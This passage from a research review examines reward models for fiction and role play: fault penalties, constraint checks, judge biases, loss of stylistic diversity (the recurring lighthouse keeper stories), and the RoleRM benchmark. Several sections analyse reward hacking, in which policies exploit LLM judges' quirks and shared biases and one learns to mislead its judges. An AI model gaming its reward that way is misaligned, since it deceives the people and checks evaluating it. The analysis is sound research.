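| 85 | A whole society that exists only as a metaphor for one emotion |
| 90 | A line from the prompt repeated as a refrain |
| 95 | A villain or skeptic converted by one short speech |
| 100 | A plot that becomes the history of a worldwide movement |
| 110 | A character whose name changes partway through |
| 135 | A late twist that makes the hero's guilty act noble |
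| 175 | System logs and official documents inserted in the prose |
| 180 | One revelation after another without a pause |

In an example of the first fault, one character says "I want to die" and another answers "You are dead." Each line is dramatic, but the exchange makes no sense. Most of the later faults concern the plot and would be harder to find by counting words. Having a villain change his mind after a speech may be fine in one story, but it becomes a flaw when the policy does it in story after story.

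The system needed three penalties for excessive length. It dropped the penalty from step 25 but had to bring back a revised version at step 45, so a fault that has disappeared from a sample can return once its penalty is removed.

Foreign-script characters appeared both here and in the experiment by Motwani and colleagues, even though one reward came from Reddit votes and the other from a rubric. Both policies were Qwen models, so this may be a tendency of that family that neither reward discouraged. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that in experiments on mathematics, a policy tends to first exploit the flaw that it already produces often and the judge often accepts.

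Baldo and colleagues report higher benchmark scores for training with penalties, but those scores come from GLM 5.2, the same model that proposed the penalties, and no people judged the stories. A policy that avoids the faults GLM 5.2 penalizes should score better with GLM 5.2, even if readers don't mind those faults. In a parallel experiment on mental-health counseling, the researchers had two other language models grade the same conversations, and their scores also showed the gain, but the researchers report no such check for the stories.

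The counseling experiment also tested repairing the reward model instead. The researchers took faults that the penalties had uncovered, built about 15,000 new comparisons in which the faulty reply loses, and retrained the reward model on these and its original 30,000 or so. Its test-set accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained against the new model still raised its reward, mostly through different faults, while its benchmark score fell. Such repairs may therefore have to continue for as long as the policy is being trained.

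### Adding checks on stated constraints

Some requirements in a writing request can be checked objectively, such as keeping a story under 300 words or opening a letter with a particular sentence. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines checks on such constraints with a quality score from a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on 200,000 human comparisons. A separate language model lists the constraints in a request and passes a text only if it meets all of them.

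The simplest way to combine the two signals is to average them, but a very good text that breaks a rule may then still earn an above-average reward. Liao and colleagues calculate a penalty that prevents this. Suppose that n texts answer one prompt, k of them break a rule, and the best of those k has a quality score of r_max. To push every rule-breaking text at least γ below the group's new average, the penalty must be at least

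δ = (n · r_max + n · γ − sum of all scores) / (n − k).

For example, suppose one text breaks a rule and scores 8, while two that follow the rules score 7 and 4. With γ = 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. This lowers the 8 to 4 and the group's average to 5, so the update favors only the text that scored 7. If every text breaks a rule, k equals n and the formula has no solution, so the system discards the group.

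Training Qwen2.5-32B on the quality score alone lengthened its texts to more than 1,400 tokens on average and lowered the share of verifiable instructions it followed from 83.4% to 80.4%. Training on the quality score and the constraint checks together raised that share to 86.7%. On the researchers' own benchmark of 890 Chinese writing tasks, Claude 4 Opus preferred the model's text to the best existing answer 11.6% of the time, up from 3.9% before training. Training on the constraint checks alone lowered that figure to 1.2%.

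Human evaluators then compared texts for 200 of these tasks, with ties allowed. RLMR won 45.5% of comparisons against the model trained on quality alone and 33.5% against the model trained on a simple average of the two signals. RLMR beat the second model overall only if it lost fewer than a third of their comparisons.

The abstract gives a much higher win rate in human evaluation, 72.75%. This equals 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%, which is a fair way to count only if RLMR tied every comparison it didn't win, so 45.5% is the safer figure. The tasks also cover 30 genres, including a doctor's reply to a grateful patient, so the results are weak evidence about fiction in particular.

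Wei and colleagues use checks of this kind to decide when a model should plan. Their reward for UniCreative subtracts 5 points from a long text without an outline or a short text with one. A long story that wins its comparison (+2) but has no outline therefore scores −3, while a losing long story with an outline scores −2. The researchers describe the model's ability to tell which tasks need planning as emergent, but the 5-point penalty for every wrong choice is a simpler explanation.

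### A reward model that explains its choice

In *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), screenwriters chose the better story in more than 4,000 pairs without giving reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote an analysis of each pair, and the researchers kept about 1,400 analyses whose verdict matched the screenwriters' choice regardless of which story came first. They trained a generative reward model to imitate these analyses, then improved it with reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on pairs where several language models agreed.

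The finished model matched screenwriters' choices on 68.3% of 500 test pairs. A Bradley–Terry model of the same size matched them on 54.1%, little better than guessing. A smaller Bradley–Terry model reached 78% on LitBench, so this baseline is surprisingly weak and may explain some of the finished model's advantage.

Li and colleagues need a reward for each story to train a story writer, but their model only compares two stories at a time. They therefore pick one story from each group at random as a reference, and every other story earns +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it loses. A group of eight stories takes seven comparisons, compared with 28 per criterion in Rubric Curriculum RL, but the rewards depend on which story is picked. If the reference is the best of the eight, the other seven all earn −1, and the policy learns nothing about which of them are better.

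People did confirm this gain. Annotators compared stories for 300 new prompts, again with ties allowed:

| Opponent | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A model trained with the Bradley–Terry reward | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The middle row doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two models also differed in how the training weighted its examples. When Li and colleagues changed only the reward model, annotators preferred the version trained with the generative reward model 62.7% of the time. This is the most direct human evidence among these four methods that a better reward produces better stories. Its main weakness is that the paper doesn't report the number of annotators or how well they agreed. The policy was also a 72-billion-parameter model with extra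 training on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text, so the reward alone doesn't explain its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from 2025.

### Testing one LLM judge with another

Researchers who train against one LLM judge usually test with a different one. This catches only some reward hacking. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of the story's true quality Q, a bias S that all LLM judges share, and a bias P that only this judge has.

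training judge: Q + S + P₁

test judge: Q + S + P₂

Training can raise Q (quality), S (the biases the judges share) and P₁ (the training judge's own quirks). P₁ doesn't affect the test judge's score, so a policy that exploited only those quirks would show no gain in that score. But a rise in S increases it just as a rise in quality would, and adding more LLM judges doesn't help if they all share the same biases. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, for example, the policy that learned to mislead gpt-oss-120b also misled GPT-4.1.

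A shared preference for machine-written prose would be one such bias. Meta reported in September 2026 that LLM judges preferred machine-written sections of research papers to the experts' originals. In the comparison of stories by reasoning and non-reasoning models, LLM judges almost always chose the reasoning models' stories, while people preferred them only slightly, which suggests a similar problem in fiction.

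The four methods differ in how far people have checked them.

| Method | Tested by LLM judges | Tested by people |
|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues | Against the untrained model and a fixed rubric | Against the untrained model only |
| Baldo and colleagues | Against training without penalties | No |
| Liao and colleagues | Against the untrained model and simpler rewards | Against simpler rewards |
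| Li and colleagues | No | Against the untrained model, a simpler reward and Gemini 2.5 Pro |

For Rubric Curriculum RL, the human and LLM results agree where they overlap. People preferred the trained model to the untrained one 70.5% of the time, which is within the LLM judges' range of 59% to 74%. The shared bias therefore can't explain most of that gain. It could still explain the new method's lead over a fixed rubric, because those two sets of stories are closer in quality and a small bias could decide the result.

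The missing human test would not be very expensive. Three readers could compare 500 pairs of stories from the two methods for $11,250, at the $7.50 per judgement that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their MFA readers.

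## The lighthouse keeper stories: how preference training narrows style

The penalties in the previous section target faults that a judge can find within one story. A model can also write acceptable stories that are nearly all alike, which a judge who reads only one of them would not notice. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, measured this sameness with five short requests, such as "Write a story", each repeated 1,000 times with four small models. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the OLMo family's training data.

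Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting "lighthouse", and the occupations keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and a keeper in 48.1%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

The models' stories share the lighthouse more than they share character names. Gemini used "Elias" more than 10,000 times per million words, while Claude used it about nine times. GPT's most common name was "Mara", which Gemini rarely used, and OLMo's was "Elara".

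### Looking for the source

Hamilton and Mimno searched for these words in 2,700 published novels and in OLMo 3's training data, using a classifier to pick out the fiction. The table shows uses per million words.

| Word | All four models | OLMo alone | Published novels | OLMo 3 web fiction | OLMo 3 post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 1,959 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
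| Elias | 2,428 | 893 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 6,626 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 85 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| mayor | 198 | 272 | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 |

Amateur fiction doesn't explain the pattern either. Only 235 of 272,600 human stories from r/WritingPrompts, or 0.09%, mention a lighthouse. The post-training data come closest to matching OLMo's use of the three names, but OLMo still writes "Elara" about 60 times as often as the fiction in those data, and "lighthouse" about 190 times as often.

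Within that fiction, the share of stories containing any of the 11 words rises from 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. This rise is the main evidence linking the lighthouse to preference training, but it is only a correlation. Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain a model without these stories to see whether the lighthouses disappeared.

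Some details of the count weaken the link further. The SFT data contain far more fiction, so they supply about 70% of the stories with one of the words (2,092 of 3,010 by the stage counts, though the paper's text gives a total of 3,053). In pairs of chosen and rejected stories, the researchers counted only the chosen one. DPO learns from the contrast between the two, so an 8% rate among chosen stories would not make the model mention lighthouses more often if the rejected stories mention them just as often. Four of the source datasets also have R1 or QwQ, the names of other language models, in their titles. Those models may have written the stories and passed on an existing tendency to use these words.

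Because OLMo 3's data are public, someone could remove the 3,000 or so stories, repeat the post-training and count the lighthouses again. Sampling stories from the checkpoints saved after each stage would take less compute and would at least show when the lighthouses first appeared.

Hamilton and Mimno guess that models write lighthouse stories because training steers them away from copyrighted characters and adult content. About three quarters of the post-training stories derive from WildChat, whose users ask for a lot of fan fiction and sexually explicit material. If a model has to avoid both, a story about an old man in a lighthouse would be among the safest options.

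### The same story continued by four checkpoints

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, sampled from successive checkpoints and measured the texture of the prose instead of counting words. They took 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 written for a set of prompts in writing workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. They cut each story at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue it. These were the base model and the same model after SFT, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses rewards that a program can check. They compared the continuations with the human author's own ending.

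The first measurement is how evenly a story moves between topics. The researchers converted each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance, or jump, from each sentence to the next. They divided the standard deviation of the jumps by their average. Four jumps of 1 give a value of 0. Three jumps of 0.5 followed by one of 2.5 have the same average but give 0.87, because the story stays with one subject and then jumps to another.

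The table shows the results for the *New Yorker* stories. Style distance measures how far the model's style is from human style overall, and style variation measures how much style differs between stories, with human stories set at 1.

| Version | Unevenness of topic jumps, compared with human text | Style distance from human text | Style variation across stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.0% lower | 0.25 | 6.03 |
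| After SFT | 15.1% lower | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| After DPO | 22.2% lower | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| After RLVR | 22.2% lower | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The final model's average jump was slightly longer than the average in human stories. Its stories therefore change subject as fast as human stories do, but at a steadier pace. SFT and DPO each account for about seven points of the loss, and RLVR adds nothing.

Training also made the endings more emotionally neutral. In the human endings, about 20% of sentences expressed conflict, 21% surprise or curiosity, and 29% were neutral. The base model's endings were more melodramatic, at 47%, 33% and 13%. After all the training, the figures were 7.5%, 13% and 45%.

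Li and colleagues consider whether the trained model is just doing what a good editor does to an overwrought draft. They reply that it overshoots and ends up further from human writing than the base model was. That is true of style, but their figures for emotion don't support it. Conflict goes from 27 points above the human level to about 12 below, which is closer, and neutral sentences go from 16 points below to 16 above, which is equally far. Their other reply is stronger. *The New Yorker* is the most heavily edited of the three sources, yet the trained model departs most from its stories. Combined conflict and surprise fell by about 21 points there, compared with six or seven for the other two. The trained model continued all three kinds of story in nearly the same style.

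The researchers call their evidence geometric, meaning that it shows where a model's writing sits relative to human writing, but not which data or rewards moved it there. No readers judged the continuations, so the study doesn't show that people find them flat. The step from the base model to SFT also changes the input, because the base model received only the story while the others received an instruction in chat format. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that chat formatting alone makes a model's stories more alike, so SFT may account for less than the full seven points. The step from SFT to DPO doesn't have this problem because both models received the chat format.

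### How surprising is the next sentence?

Flatness can also be measured by how well a model predicts the text. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) had 28 language models read professional stories up to a certain sentence and write the next one. Each model then scored its own sentence and the writer's by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token. The writers' sentences were typically two to four times as surprising as the models'.

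Part of this gap is expected, because a model tends to assign high probability to its own choices. Comparing base and instruction-tuned versions is more informative. The ratio for Gemma 3 4B on *New Yorker* stories rose from 2.21 to 3.90 with instruction tuning, and it rose in most other families too. The ratios for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B barely changed, so post-training doesn't always have this effect.

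Unpredictable prose isn't necessarily better. Sui scored the passages with WQRM, the reward model trained on professional writers' edits, and found that surprisal and quality had an average correlation of 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for machine text. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in scores. Sui describes the link as strong, but it is weak, though consistent across models.

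### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

Preference training can narrow a model's writing even when the reward model describes readers perfectly. Suppose that 60 of 100 readers prefer story A to story B. The Bradley–Terry model fits a score gap of ln(60/40) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Under the KL-penalized optimum from the first section, a policy that was equally likely to write either story ends up with odds of

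e^(0.41/β) = 1.5^(1/β)

in favor of A. At β = 1, it writes A 60% of the time, in line with the readers. At β = 0.5, it writes A 69% of the time, and at β = 0.1, 98%. The last value is a realistic one, which Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, used in all the experiments with their own method. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, credit a 2024 paper by Xiao and colleagues with showing that this kind of training amplifies the majority's taste.

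A story involves many such choices. If ten of them are independent and 60% of readers favor one option in each, a policy at β = 1 picks the majority's option in all ten only 0.6% of the time. At β = 0.1, the figure is 84%, so most of the policy's stories share the same ten features.

The same arithmetic shows how a weak preference could fill a model's output with lighthouses. Suppose a model starts at the Reddit rate of 0.09%, and a lighthouse adds a fixed amount to a story's score. To reach 51%, the odds of a lighthouse must grow about 1,200-fold. At β = 0.1, the score gap must be 0.1 × ln 1,200 ≈ 0.71, so readers would need to prefer the lighthouse story in 67% of comparisons. At β = 1, they would need to prefer it in 99.9%. Nobody has measured whether readers prefer lighthouses, and real training may stop well short of the optimum. Still, a small number of examples with a modest advantage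 could be enough to cause the increase.

Amplification is the right policy for a stranger who asks for one story, because always writing A pleases 60% of readers, while a 60 to 40 mixture pleases only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. But it serves the minority badly, since they almost never get what they like, as well as anyone who asks repeatedly or reads what other people have generated. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) makes the general point that variation is good or bad only relative to a task. For example, a model should name the same capital of France every time, but it should vary its ideas when brainstorming.

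### Raters who favor familiar text

Majority amplification requires readers to prefer one story. Zhang and colleagues describe a bias that would narrow a model's writing even among stories of equal merit. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do this when they compare texts, the learned reward contains a bonus for typical writing:

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x).

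Here r_true is the text's real merit, π_ref is the reference model's probability of writing it, which stands in for familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x,y)/β).

The last factor is the same for all texts of equal merit, so among them training raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them.

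Suppose a model opens its stories in one of three equally good ways, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α equals β, the power is 2. The squared probabilities are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. Dividing each by that sum gives new probabilities of about 66%, 24% and 11%. The most common opening has become more likely and the other two less likely, even though no reader thinks it is better written.

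To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers on several qualities. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but raters still tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the one that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model.

These values can't go straight into the formula because the researchers measured log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a story of 500 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token is about 0.001 for the whole, which at β = 0.1 gives a power of only 1.01. Even this power has some effect, because whole stories differ enormously in probability. If the tokens of one story are on average 22% more probable than those of another, the power roughly triples its odds relative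 to the other. The pairs also come from general requests to an assistant, where two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so some of the measured α may reflect a reasonable preference for clear writing.

Typicality bias also doesn't easily explain the lighthouses. It would raise each story's probability to a power, which never changes how the stories rank. In novels, web fiction and OLMo's post-training fiction, "mayor" is more common than "lighthouse", but in the models' stories "lighthouse" is 15 times as common as "mayor". Words can change rank even when whole stories don't, and a model may answer "Write a story" with something unlike its average training text. Still, the reversal suggests that something besides familiarity favored lighthouses.

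### Variety lost before preference training, and variety gained

Both mechanisms act when a model learns from preferences, but much of the loss of variety can happen earlier. Zhang and colleagues had several versions of Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, continue poems, and scored how much each version's continuations differed from one another. The base model scored 45.4%, the version after SFT 20.8%, and the version after DPO 10.8%, so each stage removed about half of the remaining variety.

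Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that even versions of the same model can lose variety at different stages of training. The version of OLMo 3 that reasons before answering lost most of its variety in SFT, which left little for DPO to remove, while the ordinary chat version lost most of it in DPO. A third version, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, typically kept 94%. On prompts from r/WritingPrompts, the trained models' stories became closer in meaning to one another but still made logically distinct claims.

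Fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model at all. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question are the same:

C = Σ p(y)².

For the three openings above, C rises from 0.38 to 0.50 after the change, a ratio of 1.3. A model's C divided by the human C is above 1 if the model is too uniform and below 1 if it is too varied.

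The researchers fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models began too uniform, with typical ratios from 1.6 to 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. The fourth model had started close to that level but became much too uniform, with a ratio of 2.2 on one survey, before more examples corrected it, so fine-tuning on a small dataset can make a model worse. On programming problems, where the measure was structural similarity, two of the models started out too varied, and fine-tuning reduced their variety towards the human level.

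The base model in *Narrative Flattening* wrote fiction with six times the human variation in style, so some narrowing was a correction. But the narrowing went too far, leaving about half the human variation.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the collision probabilities of a model and its target can't differ by more than the square root of the KL divergence between them. A model that imitates its target closely enough is therefore guaranteed to have the right amount of variety. But two probabilities can't differ by more than 1 anyway, so the bound is uninformative once the divergence exceeds 1. It very probably does for whole stories, where small errors add up over hundreds of tokens.

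More important, the result concerns imitation. Training a model to imitate more human stories brings it closer to the human distribution, while training it on more comparisons brings it closer to the sharpened optimum. This difference may be why Chakrabarty and colleagues could remove the recognizable machine style by fine-tuning on authors' books.

### Giving more weight to unusual good stories

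Developers can keep preference training but change how much each comparison counts. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) multiply the DPO loss for each pair by the winning story's deviation, meaning its average distance from the other stories written for the same prompt.

Suppose a prompt has four stories, three about lighthouse keepers and one about a tax inspector. The lighthouse stories are 0.2 apart from each other and 0.8 from the tax inspector story. A story's deviation is its average distance from the other three, which is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8)/3 = 0.4 for each lighthouse story and 0.8 for the tax inspector story. A comparison that the tax inspector story wins therefore counts twice as much as one that a lighthouse story wins. If the tax inspector story is bad, it loses its comparisons, so being unusual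 doesn't help it.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on r/WritingPrompts stories, using upvotes to measure quality. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, the method made stories 23% more diverse and lowered their quality score by 5%. That score comes from a model of Reddit votes, so it shares the weaknesses of those votes. Chung and colleagues also report that human judges found the new method more diverse than ordinary DPO in 62% of comparisons and less diverse in 26%, with no significant difference in quality. Quality fell when a prompt had too few stories, and the researchers fixed this by adjusting the objective or training only on better stories.

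Lanchantin and colleagues' method, DivPO, changes which pairs the model trains on. It generates many responses to a prompt and scores them with a reward model, then uses the most unusual high-scoring response as the chosen one and the most ordinary low-scoring response as the rejected one. This teaches the model to prefer responses that are both good and unusual. They report a 74.6% increase in story diversity with similar win rates, but the "stories" were lists of five keywords for a given title. Listing five unusual words is much easier than writing an unusual plot that holds together.

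The choice of diversity measure matters, like the choice of reward, because training increases whatever is measured. Common measures give higher scores to short texts, so *Diverse, not Short* (2025) compares responses of similar length. It reports more variety after training on only 3,000 preference pairs, with effects on quality that range from a small loss to a gain. A harder problem is that different words can tell the same story. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* tracked two features of fiction, the emotional arc and the type of opening, and found that variety in both still collapsed in models whose training was meant to preserve diversity.

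Other methods draw on the base model's variety. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) teaches a trained model to insert a special marker that switches it, for a passage, to freer writing like the base model's. Annotators rated the results more creative than the ordinary trained model's in 70.3% of cases, and the researchers report no loss of quality. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) gives the base model further training on creative writing before reinforcement learning.

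### Asking for several stories at once

Users of a finished model can change only the request or the sampling settings. They can raise the temperature to try to get more varied stories. Sampling at temperature T raises probabilities to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 2 would turn the 66%, 24% and 11% back into 50%, 30% and 20% if it applied to whole stories. But temperature applies to one token at a time, and raising it also makes nonsensical tokens more likely. Lanchantin and colleagues found that quality dropped sharply as they raised the temperature, and Yun and colleagues found that stories stayed alike even at high temperatures.

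Zhang and colleagues instead ask the model for five responses and the probability of each, a method they call verbalized sampling. They reason that a model asked for one story will most likely give the most stereotyped one, while a model asked for a distribution will most likely give a varied set. When prompted in the ordinary way with the opening words "Without a goodbye," one model wrote three stories in which a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves Liam beside a cold half of the bed. Verbalized sampling produced stories about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

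Annotators rated how different pairs of texts were on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Task | One at a time | Five at once | Five at once, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain comes from asking for five, while for stories it comes from asking for probabilities. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities (verbalized sampling) did about as well as a plain request for many answers, or worse. At least some of its tests used simple questions, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other.

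The effect on quality depends on the version of the method. The basic version lowered quality scores, but less for larger models, although the abstract of *Verbalized Sampling* emphasizes gains without sacrifice. Versions that add step-by-step thinking or spread the request over several turns avoided the drop in larger models and sometimes raised quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave these quality scores, and the annotators judged only diversity.

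### Keeping count of names

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested ways to reduce repeated names, including a request to avoid Elias and Elara, on 20 models, which wrote 44,782 stories in four languages. It measured repetition as the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name, the same collision probability that Skobelev and colleagues use. Lists of banned names moved the repetition to new names. They also more than halved the share of names that appear in civil registries, because the models began to invent names.

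The researchers' alternative separates naming from writing:

1. The model writes a story with placeholders where the names should go.
2. It proposes five sets of names, each with a probability, as in verbalized sampling.
3. A program looks up how often the model has used each name, both in earlier stories and in the current batch.
4. In the strict version, the program takes the most probable set in which every name has a frequency below 2%.
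5. It fills in the names and updates the count.

The average collision probability fell from 7.3% to 0.4%, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 250 names instead of 14. The placeholders and the five proposals cut the probability by 89%, and adding the running count brought the reduction to 95%. The names stayed almost as natural as before, with 42% to 69% of them appearing in civil registries, depending on the language. The method needs one more call to the model than a plain two-step method.

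The running count works because it carries information from one story to the next, which neither an ordinary prompt nor a reward for a single story does. But it controls only names, so the stories would still be about lighthouse keepers with different names.

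## RoleRM: a reward model for role play

In role play, a user and a model write the text together, turn by turn, with the model speaking as a character described in a profile. A story, by contrast, has one writer, who finishes it before anyone judges it. If the user plays a thief and announces that the cellar is flooding, the model, playing an innkeeper, has to respond to a flood it didn't introduce. The user is a participant as well as a reader, so even a well-written speech is a poor reply if it resolves the scene and leaves the thief nothing to do.

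A reply's quality also depends on the conversation before it. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) took five real conversations and rewrote the character's past lines to make them better or worse, without changing the user's lines. Four models then continued each version. The better histories raised the models' average score by about 0.21 on a five-point scale, and the worse ones lowered it by about 0.13.

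A role-play reply has to please one person, unlike a story, which can aim at an audience. In the same study, five volunteers rated the replies they received over 5,133 turns of conversation. The researchers took pairs of replies that a volunteer had rated differently within one session. A judge with a general rubric for role play ranked them as the volunteer had 48% of the time, no better than guessing. With a rubric derived from that volunteer's earlier ratings, the judge reached 55%, and 61% when it also saw what the volunteer wrote next. A user's next message can show what they thought of a reply, for example by correcting the character or changing the subject, and a judge of finished stories doesn't have that evidence.

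### How RoleRMBench was made

*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for role-play reward models and a reward model, RoleRM. The team comes from Tencent's Youtu Lab and three universities. RoleRMBench covers seven capabilities. The number of pairs for each can be inferred from the published percentages, and the total is 431.

| Capability | What a good reply does | Pairs |
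|---|---|---|
| Narrative | Introduces a scene, advances the plot, or works the user's new ideas into it | 54 |
| Scene transition | Moves smoothly to another time or place | 66 |
| Role consistency | Keeps the character's identity, tone, behavior and worldview, even if the user tries to derail it | 71 |
| Instruction following | Does what the user asks, or refuses in character | 50 |
| Safety | Avoids unsafe content without breaking the scene | 59 |
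| Multi-turn coherence | Remembers earlier turns and doesn't contradict them | 63 |
| Attractiveness | Keeps the user engaged through expressive language, tension and emotion | 68 |

Each item has a profile, a conversation and two possible next replies. The conversations come from four public role-play datasets, and the better replies were originally lines from novels, films and television scripts. Where a dataset had no alternative reply, the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote one. It also reworded the original lines so that a judge couldn't pick them out by their style.

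DeepSeek then removed pairs that didn't fit their category, such as a "scene transition" in which the scene never changes. Three annotators with at least a master's degree in natural language processing compared the two replies in each remaining pair. They kept a pair only if one reply was better on at least one criterion and no worse on any other. Of the 1,000 initial pairs, DeepSeek kept 713, and the annotators kept 172 of those.

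Ding and colleagues report a disagreement rate instead of kappa. It was 14.2% before DeepSeek reworded the original lines and 2.8% afterward. They describe the earlier disagreements as misjudgements by annotators who disliked the style of the human lines. This assumes the published line was the better reply, but the rewording may have improved it. The "no worse on any other" rule also excludes trade-offs, such as a reply that is truer to the character but duller, so the benchmark can't show how a judge would handle them.

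### Where existing judges fall short

The table shows the average accuracy of 17 existing reward models and four LLM judges (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), alongside RoleRM. GPT-5-mini's narrative score comes from the *RoleRMBench Leaderboard*. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Capability | Existing reward models | LLM judges | RoleRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 60% | 68% | 91% |
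| Scene transition | 64% | 66% | 91% |
| Role consistency | 57% | 65% | 80% |
| Instruction following | 63% | 78% | 94% |
| Safety | 65% | 68% | 92% |
| Multi-turn coherence | 62% | 67% | 83% |
| Attractiveness | 61% | 64% | 88% |
| Average | 62% | 68% | 88% |

The best existing reward model, InternLM2-20B, averaged 70.6%, and the best LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, averaged about 69%. These scores are effectively tied, since the standard error on 431 pairs is about two points. Two reward models scored below 50%. The LLM judges all predate 2026, so newer ones may do better.

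In Ding and colleagues' results, existing reward models score lower on role consistency than on narrative, although the paper names narrative as these models' weakest area. Role consistency is also RoleRM's weakest area and nearly the weakest for the LLM judges. With only 50 to 71 pairs per capability, a single model's score has a standard error of about six points, so the exact order of the capabilities is uncertain. LLM judges do best on instruction following, which is the closest of the seven capabilities to ordinary assistant work.

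### From rankings to ordered pairs

RoleRM's training method, Continuous Implicit Preferences, uses rankings instead of numerical scores. Ding and colleagues argue that different annotators score qualities such as emotional tone too inconsistently for a model to learn from their scores.

1. Language models write five possible replies to the same turn of a conversation.
2. A trained annotator reads the profile and the conversation, picks the best and worst replies, and then ranks all five by overall impression.
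3. The researchers convert each ranking into ordered pairs.
4. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model learns from the pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

The guidelines for the second step list faults such as forgetting the character or repeating earlier content, and they penalize wordy replies, typically those over about 80 words. If all five replies are mediocre, the annotator should choose the one most likely to keep the conversation going. That instruction makes the labels similar to an engagement signal, which a later section covers.

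"Continuous" refers to the idea that preferences lie on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss itself still uses only wins and losses, so any sense of how much better one reply is has to come from the choice of pairs. The researchers tried three ways of pairing replies ranked A to E:

- Neighbor pairs compare each reply with the next one down, giving four pairs.
- Best/worst pairs compare A with every other reply, and every other reply with E, giving seven pairs.
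- Full pairs compare every reply with every other, giving ten pairs.

The four neighbor pairs logically imply the other six, but they teach the model much less. At the start of training, when all five scores are equal, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the winner of each pair up by ½ and the loser down by ½. Adding up these pushes gives:

| Reply | Neighbor pairs | Best/worst pairs | Full pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
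| A | +½ | +2 | +2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| E | −½ | −2 | −2 |

With neighbor pairs, the comparison with C raises B's score as much as the comparison with A lowers it. The same happens to C and D, so only the scores of A and E move, and they move a quarter as much as with the other methods. Only full pairs separate the middle replies from the beginning of training. Annotators are also most likely to make mistakes on neighboring replies, because these are the closest in quality.

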